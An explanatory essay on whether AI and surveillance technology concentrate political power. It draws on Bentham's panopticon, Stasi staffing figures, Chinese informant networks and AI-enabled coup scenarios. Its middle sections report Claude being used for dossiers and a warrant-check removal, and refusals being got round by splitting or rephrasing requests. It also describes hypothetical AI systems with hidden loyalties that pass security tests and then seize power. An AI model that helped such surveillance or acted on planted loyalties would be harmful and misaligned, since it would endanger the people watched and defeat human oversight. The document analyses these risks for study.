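# Can AI and digital technology strengthen concentrated power, and what would a virtual panopticon require?

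## Panopticons, surveillance and concentrated power

A virtual panopticon is a system of sensors, records and software that could watch a whole population continuously and act on what it finds. No government has built a complete one. The name comes from the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the 1780s so that an inspector could watch any inmate at any moment without the inmates knowing when. Imagined versions range from linking existing cameras, phones and payment records to putting a wearable monitor on every person, a scenario described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

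Interest in the panopticon has grown with artificial intelligence (AI), because cheap, automatic surveillance might increase concentrated power, meaning the ability of a small group to decide for many people who can neither remove the group nor refuse its decisions. The group may be a ruler and his circle, a state agency such as a secret police, or a company. A ruler can order arrests but depends on an agency to learn whom to arrest. The agency holds the files, and its chief can become powerful in his own right. A company can rarely arrest anyone, but it may have fuller records than the police, and it can close accounts, steer what people see, or pass its data to a government. How concentrated a company's power is depends largely on whether its users could go elsewhere.

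### Bentham's prison and Foucault's reading of it

The Panopticon originated in a work compound that Samuel Bentham was organising in Russia for Prince Potemkin. He put a small circular building at its centre so that a few managers could supervise a large unskilled workforce, as *The Polyopticon* (Sherman, 2022) recounts. His brother Jeremy adapted the plan to prisons in *Panopticon*, a series of letters he wrote in Russia in 1787, and thought it would serve equally well for factories, hospitals, madhouses and schools.

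Bentham's panopticon is a ring of cells around a central lodge. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and a light iron grating on the inner side, so daylight passes through and makes the prisoner visible from the lodge. Walls between the cells hide the prisoners from one another. Blinds cover the lodge windows, and partitions inside the lodge block light from behind that would reveal whether anyone was there. A tin speaking tube runs to each cell, partly so that no prisoner can hear the inspector talking to someone else and conclude that he is busy. A building 100 feet across, with six storeys of cells, would hold 288 people.

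Bentham reasoned that perfect supervision would mean watching each person at every instant, which is impossible. The next best thing is for each person always to have reason to believe that someone is watching, and no way to confirm otherwise. Suppose an inspector can watch each prisoner for only five minutes in every hour. A prisoner who cannot tell which five minutes has to behave for the whole hour. This uncertainty lets one inspector supervise many prisoners, and Bentham claimed that a single person could inspect more people than had ever been housed under one roof.

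Bentham thought someone had to actually watch the prisoners for as much of the time as possible, because they would test whether the surveillance was real. They would try a small offence, then a larger one if nothing happened, and so learn whether inspection was loose or strict. He therefore proposed lodging the inspector's family in the tower as well. He expected them to watch the prisoners without pay because they would have little else to look at.

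The panopticon was also designed to keep watch on the guards, a purpose that most later uses of the word leave out. The head keeper could see his subordinates as easily as the prisoners, so a prisoner whom a guard abused had some hope of redress. Bentham thought a magistrate in the lodge could inspect the whole of Newgate, the London prison, in a quarter of an hour, instead of opening nine hundred cells one after another while the staff tidied up the worst of them. He also wanted the doors open to the public, whom he called "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". He offered all this as an answer to the question of who guards the guards. Bentham published the letters in 1791 and pursued the scheme through years of contracts, chosen sites and delays until it was finally rejected.

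The Panopticon is famous today mainly because of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Discipline & Punish*, Foucault (1977) treated the building as a diagram of how power works in modern institutions generally. The inmate can always see the tower but can never check whether anyone is in it, which makes power, in Foucault's phrase, "visible and unverifiable". Surveillance can then have a permanent effect even though the inspector looks only occasionally, and it matters little who the inspector is, because the prisoner comes to enforce the rules on himself. Bentham wanted a cheaper and more humane prison, but Foucault saw in his design a model of a society whose schools, factories and hospitals train people to supervise themselves.

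Scholars disagree about how well the Panopticon describes digital surveillance. Sherman calls it a faulty model for AI in cities, because many separate systems now do the sensing and their data need not converge on a central tower. Bax (2025), in *Rise of the algopticon*, accepts more of the comparison but argues that algorithmic surveillance has replaced visibility with invisibility and discipline with prediction. Bentham's prisoner behaves because he knows about the tower, but someone who doesn't know that an algorithm has put them in a risk category has no reason to behave differently. A government that wants obedience therefore has to let people know it is watching, although one that wants to catch conspirators may prefer that they forget.

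### Collecting, analysing, acting and changing conduct

Discussions of surveillance often conflate four things: collecting data, analysing it, acting on it, and people changing their behaviour because of it. Each can happen without the others. The Stasi (Ministry for State Security), communist East Germany's secret police, provides examples because its archive is open to the people it spied on, to researchers and to journalists.

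Collection means obtaining material, for example by opening a letter, tapping a call or receiving an informant's report. Analysis means working out from that material who a person is, whom he knows and what he may be planning. Julia Angwin's ProPublica article *You Know Who Else Collected Metadata?* describes an archived chart on which a Stasi officer drew by hand forty-six connections between one target and relatives, places and meetings. *Inside the NSA's Secret Tool for Mapping Your Social Network* (Gellman, 2020) reports that computers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) worked around the clock to arrange the phone records it held in 2013 into chains of contacts for everyone. Richard Ledgett, an NSA official, told Gellman there was no cause for concern because the links stayed unassembled until someone ran a query. Gellman and Ledgett disagreed about where collection stops and analysis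 starts, which matters for any law that permits one and restricts the other.

Action is the watcher's next step, such as an arrest, a lost job or a visit from the police. Surveillance does not always lead to action. Another of Angwin's files is about a man who wrote oppositional poetry. The Stasi set three informants on him, but the regime fell before it did anything more.

The remaining effect, called the chilling effect, is that people give up lawful speech or action because someone may be watching. It can occur even if no data is collected. *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka, 2012), an account from the agency that keeps the Stasi's files, holds that the crucial element of power in East Germany was the myth of an all-powerful and omnipresent service. People knew enough about the Stasi to fear it but could not tell when they were safe. Bentham's tower relies on very similar uncertainty,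 although Bentham wanted it open to visitors and the Stasi wanted none.

### The staffing limit

According to the Stasi Records Archive, East Germany's secret police had 91,015 full-time employees by 1988 and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, who informed under aliases on colleagues, neighbours and friends. By Jedlitschka's figures, the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 180 of East Germany's 16.4 million inhabitants, while the KGB had one for every 595 people in the Soviet Union. Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi* calls it the largest secret police in the world per head of population by the 1980s. *The Stasi: Myth and Reality* estimates that, including informants, about one East German adult in fifty was working for the Stasi in any given year of the 1970s and 1980s.

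Even so, the Stasi could not follow most people most of the time. One of the reports that ProPublica obtained shows how much work it took to follow one man. An agent began following him at 4:15 on a Friday afternoon in September 1979, stayed outside his flat all night, and handed over at seven in the morning to a second agent, who continued until ten that evening. In nearly thirty hours, they learned that he had dropped off his laundry, driven a child around while keeping to the speed limit, and delivered some rolls of wallpaper.

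Watching one person around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or slightly more than four officers working forty hours each. If all 91,000 Stasi employees had done nothing else, they could have followed about 22,000 people at a time, roughly one East German in 750. But the payroll also included passport inspectors, bodyguards and staff in the weapons trade. The staffing limit is the cap on surveillance and coercion that comes from needing enough people who are willing to do the work.

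Informants made it easier for the Stasi to collect information because they were already present, but somebody still had to read their reports. The surviving records run to 111 kilometres, including about 12 kilometres of file cards from some 5,700 indexes, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *About the archives*. The central card file alone covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans. Not everyone with a card was watched closely. Personal files range from a few pages from a routine check to more than a hundred volumes. Telephone taps yielded limited information because ordinary East Germans had no telephone, and the recordings came mostly from international calls, hotels, diplomats and journalists.

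The Stasi began to install computers in the late 1960s, Siemens machines at first. According to Jedlitschka, its system for storing and distributing information worked extremely well to the end, and he rejects the explanation that it collapsed because it had more files than it could handle. In his account, the party leadership failed in the autumn of 1989 because it did not respond to the reports in time and gave the service no clear goals. Officers lost direction and motivation while hundreds of thousands of people took to the streets, and one of the most efficient secret police states in existence broke down without a shot. This suggests that better data processing alone would not have saved the regime.

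The Stasi has become the standard comparison for digital surveillance. When Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed the agency's programmes in 2013, a former Stasi lieutenant colonel, Wolfgang Schmidt, remarked that for his service such powers "would have been a dream come true". Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, reports the remark and warns that the popular picture of the NSA as a better-equipped Stasi is historically inaccurate. Roland Jahn, then head of the Stasi files agency, said the agencies differed in purpose, because the Stasi existed to keep one party in power. German journalists pointed out that no court or parliament had supervised the Stasi. On this view, the NSA could collect and analyse far more than the Stasi ever did, but it did not serve a group that nobody could vote out. Spiekermann still thought that the US presidency risked undermining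 the constitutional checks on it.

### What AI adds

Older computers could store and search the Stasi's cards, but they could do little of the looking, reading and deciding that filled its officers' days. Three kinds of AI matter most for that work.

Facial recognition software identifies people in pictures by converting each face into a list of numbers and comparing it with lists made from photographs of known people. Two images of the same person give similar lists. The software returns a possible match with a score, and someone has to choose how high the score must be to accept the match. Where cameras are dense enough, someone could compile a record of the man with the wallpaper and everyone else on the street afterwards, without posting an agent outside his door.

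Large language models can do much of the reading that surveillance requires. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text to predict the next token, a small unit of text or image data. The models can then translate, summarise and answer questions about documents. A keyword search finds only the words on its list, but a language model can often detect a complaint about the government that uses none of those words, such as a joke or a roundabout phrase. Language models also make mistakes, and across millions of messages even a small error rate means that many people are wrongly flagged.

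An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a database, that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. With the necessary access, an agent could detect a flagged message, retrieve the sender's travel and bank records, draft a report, and freeze an account or send a warning. Agents therefore extend automation from analysis to actions that can be taken through a computer, though people still have to make arrests.

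Writers who expect AI to concentrate power argue that it could let a few people do work that once took hundreds of thousands of officers and informants, any of whom might refuse. Others hold that a technology's effects depend on institutions and culture. They argue that governments, including China's, use the same cameras and models for different ends, and that the Chinese state still relies on a large network of human informants. A third group argues that digital technology also weakens rulers, because it helps citizens find one another, spread information that officials want to hide and organise opposition.

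## The case that AI lets fewer people control more

The argument that AI will concentrate power begins with the staffing limit. Versions of it differ, but most rest on four premises:

1. Rulers have needed many people to watch, judge and punish a population, and those people could refuse.
2. AI can do a growing share of that work.
3. The price of having AI do it is falling fast.
4. Most of the necessary data already exist, and governments can lawfully obtain much of them.

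The conclusion is that a small group will be able to control more people with fewer helpers. Control here includes both surveillance and force, and the evidence is much stronger for surveillance.

### Patel, Amodei and Harari

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that some mass surveillance is already legal in the United States and that a lack of manpower has prevented it. No agency has enough staff to monitor every camera, read every message and cross-check every transaction. Once AI can do this, Patel thinks, only the political expectation that American governments do not behave this way will prevent authoritarian rule. He would like AI to help citizens restrain the government just as much, but he doubts that it will. In his view, AI multiplies the assets and authority people already have, and the government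 starts with a monopoly on violence.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei puts more weight on conscience. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and there are often limits to how inhumane those people will be. An autocracy that ran on AI would not face those limits. Amodei imagines an AI that breaks into computer systems, reads the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. By looking across billions of conversations, it could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". A ruler with such a list could arrest particular people and, as the political scientist Xu Xu has argued about digital surveillance generally, spend less on buying everyone else's acceptance.

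Amodei is describing AI that does not exist yet, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expects it within a year or two, though he grants that progress may not continue at its present rate. Besides surveillance, he fears swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen, propaganda that an AI tailors to one person over years, and AI advice on strategy. The drones matter most for the staffing limit because they would replace soldiers.

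Amodei has interests of his own as chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He argues for providing AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and he wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China, where some of his competitors are. But he also sees danger outside China. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including by implication his own. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but he thinks a government might get around these safeguards because AI tools need so few operators.

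The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that twentieth-century dictatorships gathered more information in one place than anyone could process fast enough to make good decisions. Democracies did better because they spread information and decisions among many people and institutions. Machine learning could reverse that advantage because it works better with more data. A government that ignored privacy and put the records of a billion people into one database would get better algorithms than a government with partial records on a million. Harari also expects AI to strengthen the powerful because it will always obey them, and he thinks people should worry about that obedience rather than the machine rebellions common in science fiction.

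Harari's point about databases concerns how well a central government can make decisions, not how many staff it needs. It is also open to doubt, because more computing power would have helped Soviet planners handle the volume of reports but would have helped less with false figures from factory managers.

### Why it matters that people can refuse

One of Patel's examples of refusal is the fall of the Berlin Wall, when, he says, East German border guards refused to fire on people trying to leave. The events were less dramatic, but they support his point. On 9 November 1989, a party spokesman announced prematurely that East Germans could cross the border at once. Thousands gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse checkpoint in Berlin, where Harald Jäger, a Stasi lieutenant colonel, was in charge of passport control. As Mary Elise Sarotte recounts in *The Collapse* (2014), Jäger repeatedly telephoned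 his superiors for instructions. They told him to let out the loudest people and stamp their passports so that they could not come back. The crowd kept growing, and at about 11:30 p.m. Jäger had the gates opened without permission.

Jäger's orders that evening were to hold the crossing, and nobody ordered him to shoot. His men were armed, and he concluded that holding it any longer was likely to get people killed. An automatic gate that opened only on a signal from headquarters would have stayed shut. Jäger had also served at the border for more than twenty years, so he was the kind of officer the regime expected to rely on. Screening staff for loyalty does little to prevent refusal if loyal people change their minds when circumstances change.

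Refusal does not always work. In May 1989 the commander of China's 38th Army refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him, and in June troops under other officers killed hundreds of people or more. Jäger's decision mattered because he was in charge of the gate and his superiors had no time to replace him. Patel suggests that the best example may be Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. That case is less relevant here because Petrov was judging a faulty sensor's warning and had not been asked to repress anyone.

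In The Innovator's *How AI Is Fueling The Age Of Mass Surveillance*, AI governance specialist Kay Firth-Butterfield summarises an argument from the legal publication Lawfare that soldiers may hesitate before firing on civilians because they have a conscience, while an automated system has none. The argument is strongest for open violence against crowds and weaker for desk work. The Stasi never ran short of informants, and its officers read letters and filed reports for four decades. The number of hours in a working day was the main limit on everyday surveillance in East Germany. Refusal to follow orders became decisive only at the end, when the regime was already failing.

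### How much of the work AI already does

Some of the best evidence on whether AI lets fewer people control more comes from misuse that AI companies detect on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found and banned between January and July 2026. Governments or their contractors ran most of them.

In several of these operations, Claude did the work of analysts. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The operators had Claude translate and summarise material in several languages and turn it into dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of the Falun Gong movement. Each dossier followed a template with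 a heading for leverage that officials might use against the person. The unit clearly saved labour, but it is hard to say how much without a headcount for the earlier teams.

Claude also replaced engineers. One consultant, probably based in Bamako, used it to build a system called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers all three of the country's mobile networks, with about 25 million SIM cards. It can recognise a speaker's voice after he changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings from phone movements, and write a dossier on any number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the part of the system that writes the dossiers.

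The same cases show where people are still necessary. A police academy student in China had Claude name ten private citizens for "control", which meant intercepting them on their way to file complaints, summoning them for coercive talks, or watching their movements. Claude could draw up the list, but officers would have to intercept and summon the people on it. In another operation, someone who knew no Arabic used Claude to write to potential informants in Syria in the local dialect and to translate their replies as they arrived. The operator also looked for Uyghurs with family in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, but those family ties provide leverage only because the police there can reach the relatives.

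The reach of these operations is also far from universal. An Iranian organisation with seven departments and offices across the provinces claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, roughly one Iranian in 14,000. Claude analysed 155,216 posts for it and identified 39 opposition accounts. A Chinese contractor's automated briefing system handled between 15 and just over 30 news articles a day. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and it sees only activity on its own service. The cases therefore cannot show how common such work is or how it compares with what agencies do on their own systems.

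Harari wrote in 2018 that Israeli microphones, cameras, drones and spy software, with algorithms to analyse the results, let surprisingly few soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank. He gives no figure for the soldiers, and those on patrol can call on a large army. He also describes a mistaken arrest in October 2017, after a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning". Facebook's software mistranslated the words as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him before they discovered the error. Firth-Butterfield cites a 2024 study by researchers at MIT and Penn State in which language models assessed home security videos. The models sometimes recommended calling the police when the videos showed no crime, and different models gave different answers about the same video. Models have improved since, but a government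 that uses them to judge people would still be choosing to accept some wrongful accusations.

Claude sometimes refused requests, although Harari and Patel both assume that AI will do as it is told. It declined to help with covert interrogation in the Syrian operation, and it refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building spyware. These refusals were easy to get round. The Iranian operator had more success after splitting the job into small pieces that looked innocent, and the Chinese student got the ten names by rephrasing a request that Claude had first refused. Lakana 360 runs on models stored on computers in Mali, so Anthropic could ban the consultant's account but could not switch the system off.

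A model that refuses could in principle do what Jäger did, but a government can replace a model much more easily than it can replace an army. Patel expects freely available models to trail the best commercial ones by about a year, and a year-old model is good enough to describe a camera feed. He recorded the episode because the US government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for mass surveillance. He still wants models to have moral convictions of their own, but he admits that this only moves the problem, because somebody has to decide which convictions they get.

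### Falling costs and existing data

Patel says that a given level of AI capability becomes ten times cheaper every year, and he applies this to the cost of processing video from every security camera in America, starting from $30 billion a year. Text is far cheaper to process than video. At the ten cents per million tokens that he quotes for a good open model, reading 10,000 tokens of messages a day for each of East Germany's 16.4 million people would cost about $6 million a year, or about $66 for each full-time Stasi employee. This leaves out the cost of collecting and storing the messages and writing reports on them, but a government could easily afford even ten times as much.

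The price of AI cannot keep falling tenfold each year for ever, and police salaries, prison places and cameras are not getting cheaper at that rate. Once reading with AI costs almost nothing, these other expenses limit what a government can do with the results, and further falls in the price of AI make little difference.

Patel argues that the government can buy records Americans share with third parties, such as banks, phone companies and email providers, in bulk without a warrant. Agencies can buy a good deal from commercial data brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. According to The Innovator, a bill to close this loophole passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and then stalled in the Senate. But Patel goes too far in arguing that Americans have no constitutional protection for anything they share with a third party. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the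 Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's phone location history from a phone company, and lower courts have protected the contents of emails.

Amodei points to a legal gap that does not depend on brokers. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution. In the past nobody could have sorted through that much talk, but AI could transcribe it all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. According to Scientific American, existing surveillance rules come from an era when human analysts reviewed the records. A rule that permits collection may have been harmless only because there were too few people to examine the material.

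Legal limits on obtaining data matter mostly in countries where courts can stop the government. In Mali, the safeguard was a piece of software that one consultant could have removed. In every country, the argument depends on whether the records exist and someone can combine them, and both are now true of phone, payment and message records for most people in most countries.

### From watching to force

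The conclusion depends mainly on the premise that AI can do a growing share of the work, which must include using force as well as analyzing data. Cheap computing and plentiful data could let a small group know a great deal about everyone. But if the group still needs thousands of police officers and soldiers to act on what it knows, those people can refuse.

One way around this is to use AI to watch the enforcers. Officers who know that software reads their messages will find it harder to discuss whether to obey, so each may go along with an order that most of them privately oppose. Bentham's lodge was meant to expose guards who abused prisoners, but it would also have exposed guards who were too lenient. Watching the enforcers would make refusing riskier without replacing anyone, and it requires only technology that the Chinese and Iranian operators already had.

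Automating analysis also reduces the number of insiders who could expose a surveillance programme to the press. But the few technicians who remain have access to more, so each is a greater risk to the ruler. Edward Snowden could disclose so much about the NSA partly because he had worked as a systems administrator.

AI could replace human enforcers entirely, but this is still a forecast. Patel expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the armed forces, government and business within twenty years, including the police. Amodei notes that the war in Ukraine has already brought drone warfare, though not yet with fully autonomous drones. His main fear about fully autonomous drones is that one person or a handful could operate an army of them without anyone else's cooperation. If that happens, it follows almost directly that fewer people could control more. So far, AI has much reduced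 the number of people needed for surveillance but only slightly reduced the number needed for coercion.

### AI-enabled coups

The most detailed account of how a few people could take power without relying on human support comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking, and ask what would then prevent a coup.

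In the past, plotters' need for helpers was a large part of what stopped them. Suppose a plot involves 100 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. With ten people it rises to about 90 per cent, and with a thousand it is practically zero. These figures are only an illustration, because real plotters choose people they trust and people influence one another, but they show why cutting the number of helpers could matter more than making each helper more loyal.

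The paper describes three ways AI could cut that number. The simplest is for a head of state or military commander to replace personnel with AI systems that obey only him or her. Governments would have ordinary reasons to automate, such as cost, speed and competition with rival armies, so the people who might have refused an unlawful order could be gone years before anyone gave one. Robots would make a coup easy if they were built to follow the president, but would obstruct one if they were built to follow the law.

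Hidden loyalties in AI systems would let someone plan a coup without holding office. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers inside it, could train a system that behaves normally until it is time to act for them. In one hypothetical scenario, military robots pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. If AI systems help to build their successors, a loyalty planted in one model could pass into later ones and into every organisation that buys them. The plotters would need to corrupt only part of an army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

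The remaining possibility is exclusive access to the best systems. If one company or agency had AI far ahead of everyone else's, its leaders could set huge numbers of copies to work as strategists, hackers and weapons designers. They could build up money, influence and military advantage before acting openly. Their lead might grow quickly if AI also speeds up AI research. Amodei has the same worry about countries. He answers people who expect defensive technology to keep up with attacks by arguing that drones and cyberdefences will work only for those whose AI is about as good as the attacker's.

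Most of the report's remedies restore the need for several parties to agree. Developers should write and enforce rules against using their models to seize power, and let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties. They should share their most capable systems with several bodies, so that no small group has sole use of them. Governments should buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier, so that one corrupted model could not control them all.

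All of this depends on AI that can do these jobs, and no one has carried out such a coup. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power for itself. Plotters unsure of their AI's loyalty would therefore be taking a considerable risk, though people have attempted coups against worse odds.

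### Could such power become permanent?

Most tyrannies have ended, whether because colleagues deposed the ruler, crowds brought down the government, a foreign army defeated it, or the ruler died and the successor changed course. The entrenchment claim is that AI could prevent all of these, so that a group in power could never lose it and nobody could correct its mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a "stable unremovable totalitarian regime" alongside human extinction as an existential risk, meaning a harm from which humanity could never recover.

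The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of the case in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He first explained why totalitarian rule had not lasted. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less willing to use terror and the example of richer, freer countries weakened the elite's faith in the system. He then considered developments that could remove these weaknesses. Better surveillance would help a regime find opponents, and genetic screening might let it identify people inclined to dissent. Life extension could keep a ruler in office indefinitely, and a world government would leave no freer country for comparison. Caplan guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and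 last for at least a thousand years.

Amodei thinks power could become entrenched without a world government. If several great powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to resist with. Harari adds an economic reason. Twentieth-century rulers depended on workers and soldiers, who could use that dependence to make political demands. If machines do the work, people may lose that bargaining power, because a general strike would not hurt a government that did not need their labor.

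Insiders remove more dictators than the public does, which limits these arguments about rulers and the public. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205, about two-thirds, and popular uprisings removed 32. Surveillance of the public does little to protect a ruler from his own defence minister. AI may even intensify rivalry among insiders, because whoever runs the surveillance system has power over the rest of the leadership. Stalin's colleagues feared his former security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, enough to arrest him within four months of Stalin's death.

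A ruler could turn the system on his colleagues, and he would need fewer of them if machines carried out his orders. That would weaken the threat from rivals but leave the problem of succession, since he will eventually die and his successor may want to use the system differently. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, proposes that an AI could preserve the founder's instructions and enforce them indefinitely, comparing copies of itself to catch any drift. This would require AI whose goals stay the same for centuries, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The founder's heirs would also be subject to the AI, along with everyone else.

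## The case that institutions and culture decide

Some scholars think surveillance depends mostly on staff and organisation, and that AI will not change this. In their view, a government needs more than technology. It also needs an organisation that can direct thousands of offices, people close enough to a suspect to know what he says at home, and a public that tolerates being watched. A ruler who lacks these gains much less from cameras and software than one who has them.

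This argument can hold even if AI is powerful. China is its hardest test, because it has the largest AI-based public surveillance system in the world. If even China relies mainly on people, countries with less equipment probably do too.

### Counting informants and targets

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College in California, argues that Chinese surveillance relies mainly on human labour. Most of the relevant figures are secret, so he drew on local yearbooks. He explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that China has nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions, and most publish a yearbook of their accomplishments, including those of the police. Some officials include how many informants they have recruited or how many people they are watching. Pei spent six years collecting these figures and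 used them to estimate national totals.

By his estimate, 9.8 to 15.4 million people, or 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, are general informants, known as *xinxiyuan*. This excludes the more specialised informants whom the police recruit. Between 7.3 and 12.7 million people are on two watch lists, Key Populations and Key Individuals. The second list includes repeat petitioners, followers of banned religious groups, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities.

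General informants make up a similar share of the population in China as in East Germany, where the Stasi's unofficial collaborators were a little over 1 per cent. But China has far fewer full-time secret police for its size. Pei told Mercy Kuo, in her *Diplomat* interview *'The Sentinel State'*, that China's main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents, and that a force in proportion to the Stasi would have 8.4 million.

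These totals are rough. Counties decide what to publish, the ones that disclose numbers may not be typical, and officials who report recruitment as an achievement have a reason to exaggerate it. Many recruits also do little. In WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024), Pei says local reports show an average of 0.4 pieces of information per informant, which means at least 60 per cent delivered nothing. He thinks people sign up because refusing is risky, then avoid spying on neighbours and colleagues. A taxi driver, for example, has to renew his licence every year and may lose it if he turns the police down.

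According to Rachel Cheung's interview *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (2024), what the informants do report is mostly what people think of policies and leaders, and what they are saying about jobs or house prices. Only about 3 per cent of it concerns what officials call enemy intelligence, such as the activities of a known dissident. In a country without free elections or an independent press, the informants partly substitute for opinion polls.

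### Party committees and five-person teams

An informant's report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Pei thinks China's main advantage over earlier communist states is its political-legal committees, Communist Party bodies that oversee domestic security at every level of government. At the start of each year, the central political-legal committee holds a conference to set the agenda, which local committees pass down through further meetings. They divide the work among the police, universities, state-owned companies and neighbourhood committees, an arrangement Pei calls distributed surveillance.

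Spreading surveillance across many organizations costs the state little, because companies and universities pay for much of it. Dividing the work also protects the leadership. The Stasi did nearly all of East Germany's surveillance, and Pei considers it dangerous to give one agency so much information and so many agents, because it could turn on the party. Insiders remove more dictators than popular uprisings do, so a ruler may sensibly accept some inefficiency in return for several weaker agencies that compete with one another.

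Close surveillance still takes a lot of labour. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the National People's Congress, local authorities may assign a team of five to watch one person. If all of China's roughly two million uniformed police worked in such teams, they could cover 400,000 people, or between 3 and 6 per cent of those on the watch lists. Pei thinks the system works because the lists are short, and that it could be overwhelmed if an economic slump drove another 1 per cent of the population into protest.

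He considers the Chinese system more powerful than the Stasi, largely because police can follow a phone from Beijing to Shanghai. But he points out that cameras need constant cleaning and networks need repair, and that local governments short of money pay about 85 per cent of domestic security costs. He also says people can defeat the technology by wearing a mask or leaving their phone behind.

The protests against COVID lockdowns in November 2022 only partly support that last point. Most protesters were not on any watch list, so the system failed to anticipate them. Many hid their faces but carried their phones, and police used location data to identify them. Leaving a phone at home is hard in a city where people pay, travel and meet friends by phone. The police still had to visit the protesters in person, which is the part of the work that Pei emphasises.

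### What other countries can import

If organisation matters as much as Pei thinks, selling Chinese equipment abroad should spread Chinese-style control less than many American politicians fear. Greitens's *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020) quotes the Democratic congressman Adam Schiff, who said at a congressional hearing in May 2019 that such exports gave countries the tools to emulate Beijing's model of social and political control. Pei answers that governments can buy the hardware but "cannot import the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Few other ruling parties have cells in companies, universities and neighbourhoods, or as much influence over who gets a job or a licence. Without that influence, he argues, a government would struggle to keep a vast network of mostly unpaid informants.

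In *Foreign Affairs*, Pei called the Chinese security apparatus impossible to export, but he told Kuo that buyers would see "a real and substantial improvement" in their surveillance. Both can be true, because a government can fall far short of China and still become much better at finding its opponents. Project Syndicate's *China Is Exporting Its AI Surveillance State* puts more weight on the improvement and argues that closer integration with China appears to be making developing countries less liberal. Such a pattern would be hard to interpret, since rulers who already plan repression have the most reason to buy the equipment.

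AI has also widened what a government can import. When Pei was writing, governments mainly imported cameras, networks and service contracts. The consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service supplied something closer to the skills of an analysis department. Mali did not need a party with millions of members to get automatic dossiers on phone users, although it would need officers to act on them.

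### Who decides what technology is for

While Pei examines how a state uses technology, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson ask why people developed it. In their book *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that those who hold power steer invention towards their own aims. *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, an essay adapted from the book, applies this argument to surveillance. Technology companies collected personal data on a vast scale because targeted advertising made it profitable, and because their leaders believed that many decisions were too complex for ordinary people. Governments that wanted to watch their citizens also encouraged this collection. Acemoglu and Johnson think that different incentives would have produced different technology.

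Their best evidence comes from the history of work. In the three decades after the Second World War, American companies automated many jobs but also created new tasks for workers, and wages rose at every level of education. From about 1980 companies put automation first, and the pay of less educated workers stagnated or fell. Acemoglu's lecture *Technology and inequality in the past and the future* (2023) attributes the change partly to weaker unions, less public money for open-ended research, and taxes that favoured machines over labour. Machines improved quickly in both periods, so technical progress alone does not explain why workers fared so differently. But Acemoglu concedes that digital technology may also have made automation easier, and that effect is hard to separate from the change in institutions.

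Acemoglu and Johnson use HIV research to show that people can redirect technology. In the late 1980s there was very little work on treatments. Activists changed public opinion and demanded research, governments funded it, and by the late 1990s there were drugs that slowed the disease. The example is encouraging, but the activists wanted scientists to start something, while opponents of surveillance want governments to refrain from using a tool that already exists and has many other uses. For example, the same language model can translate intercepted letters and medical leaflets.

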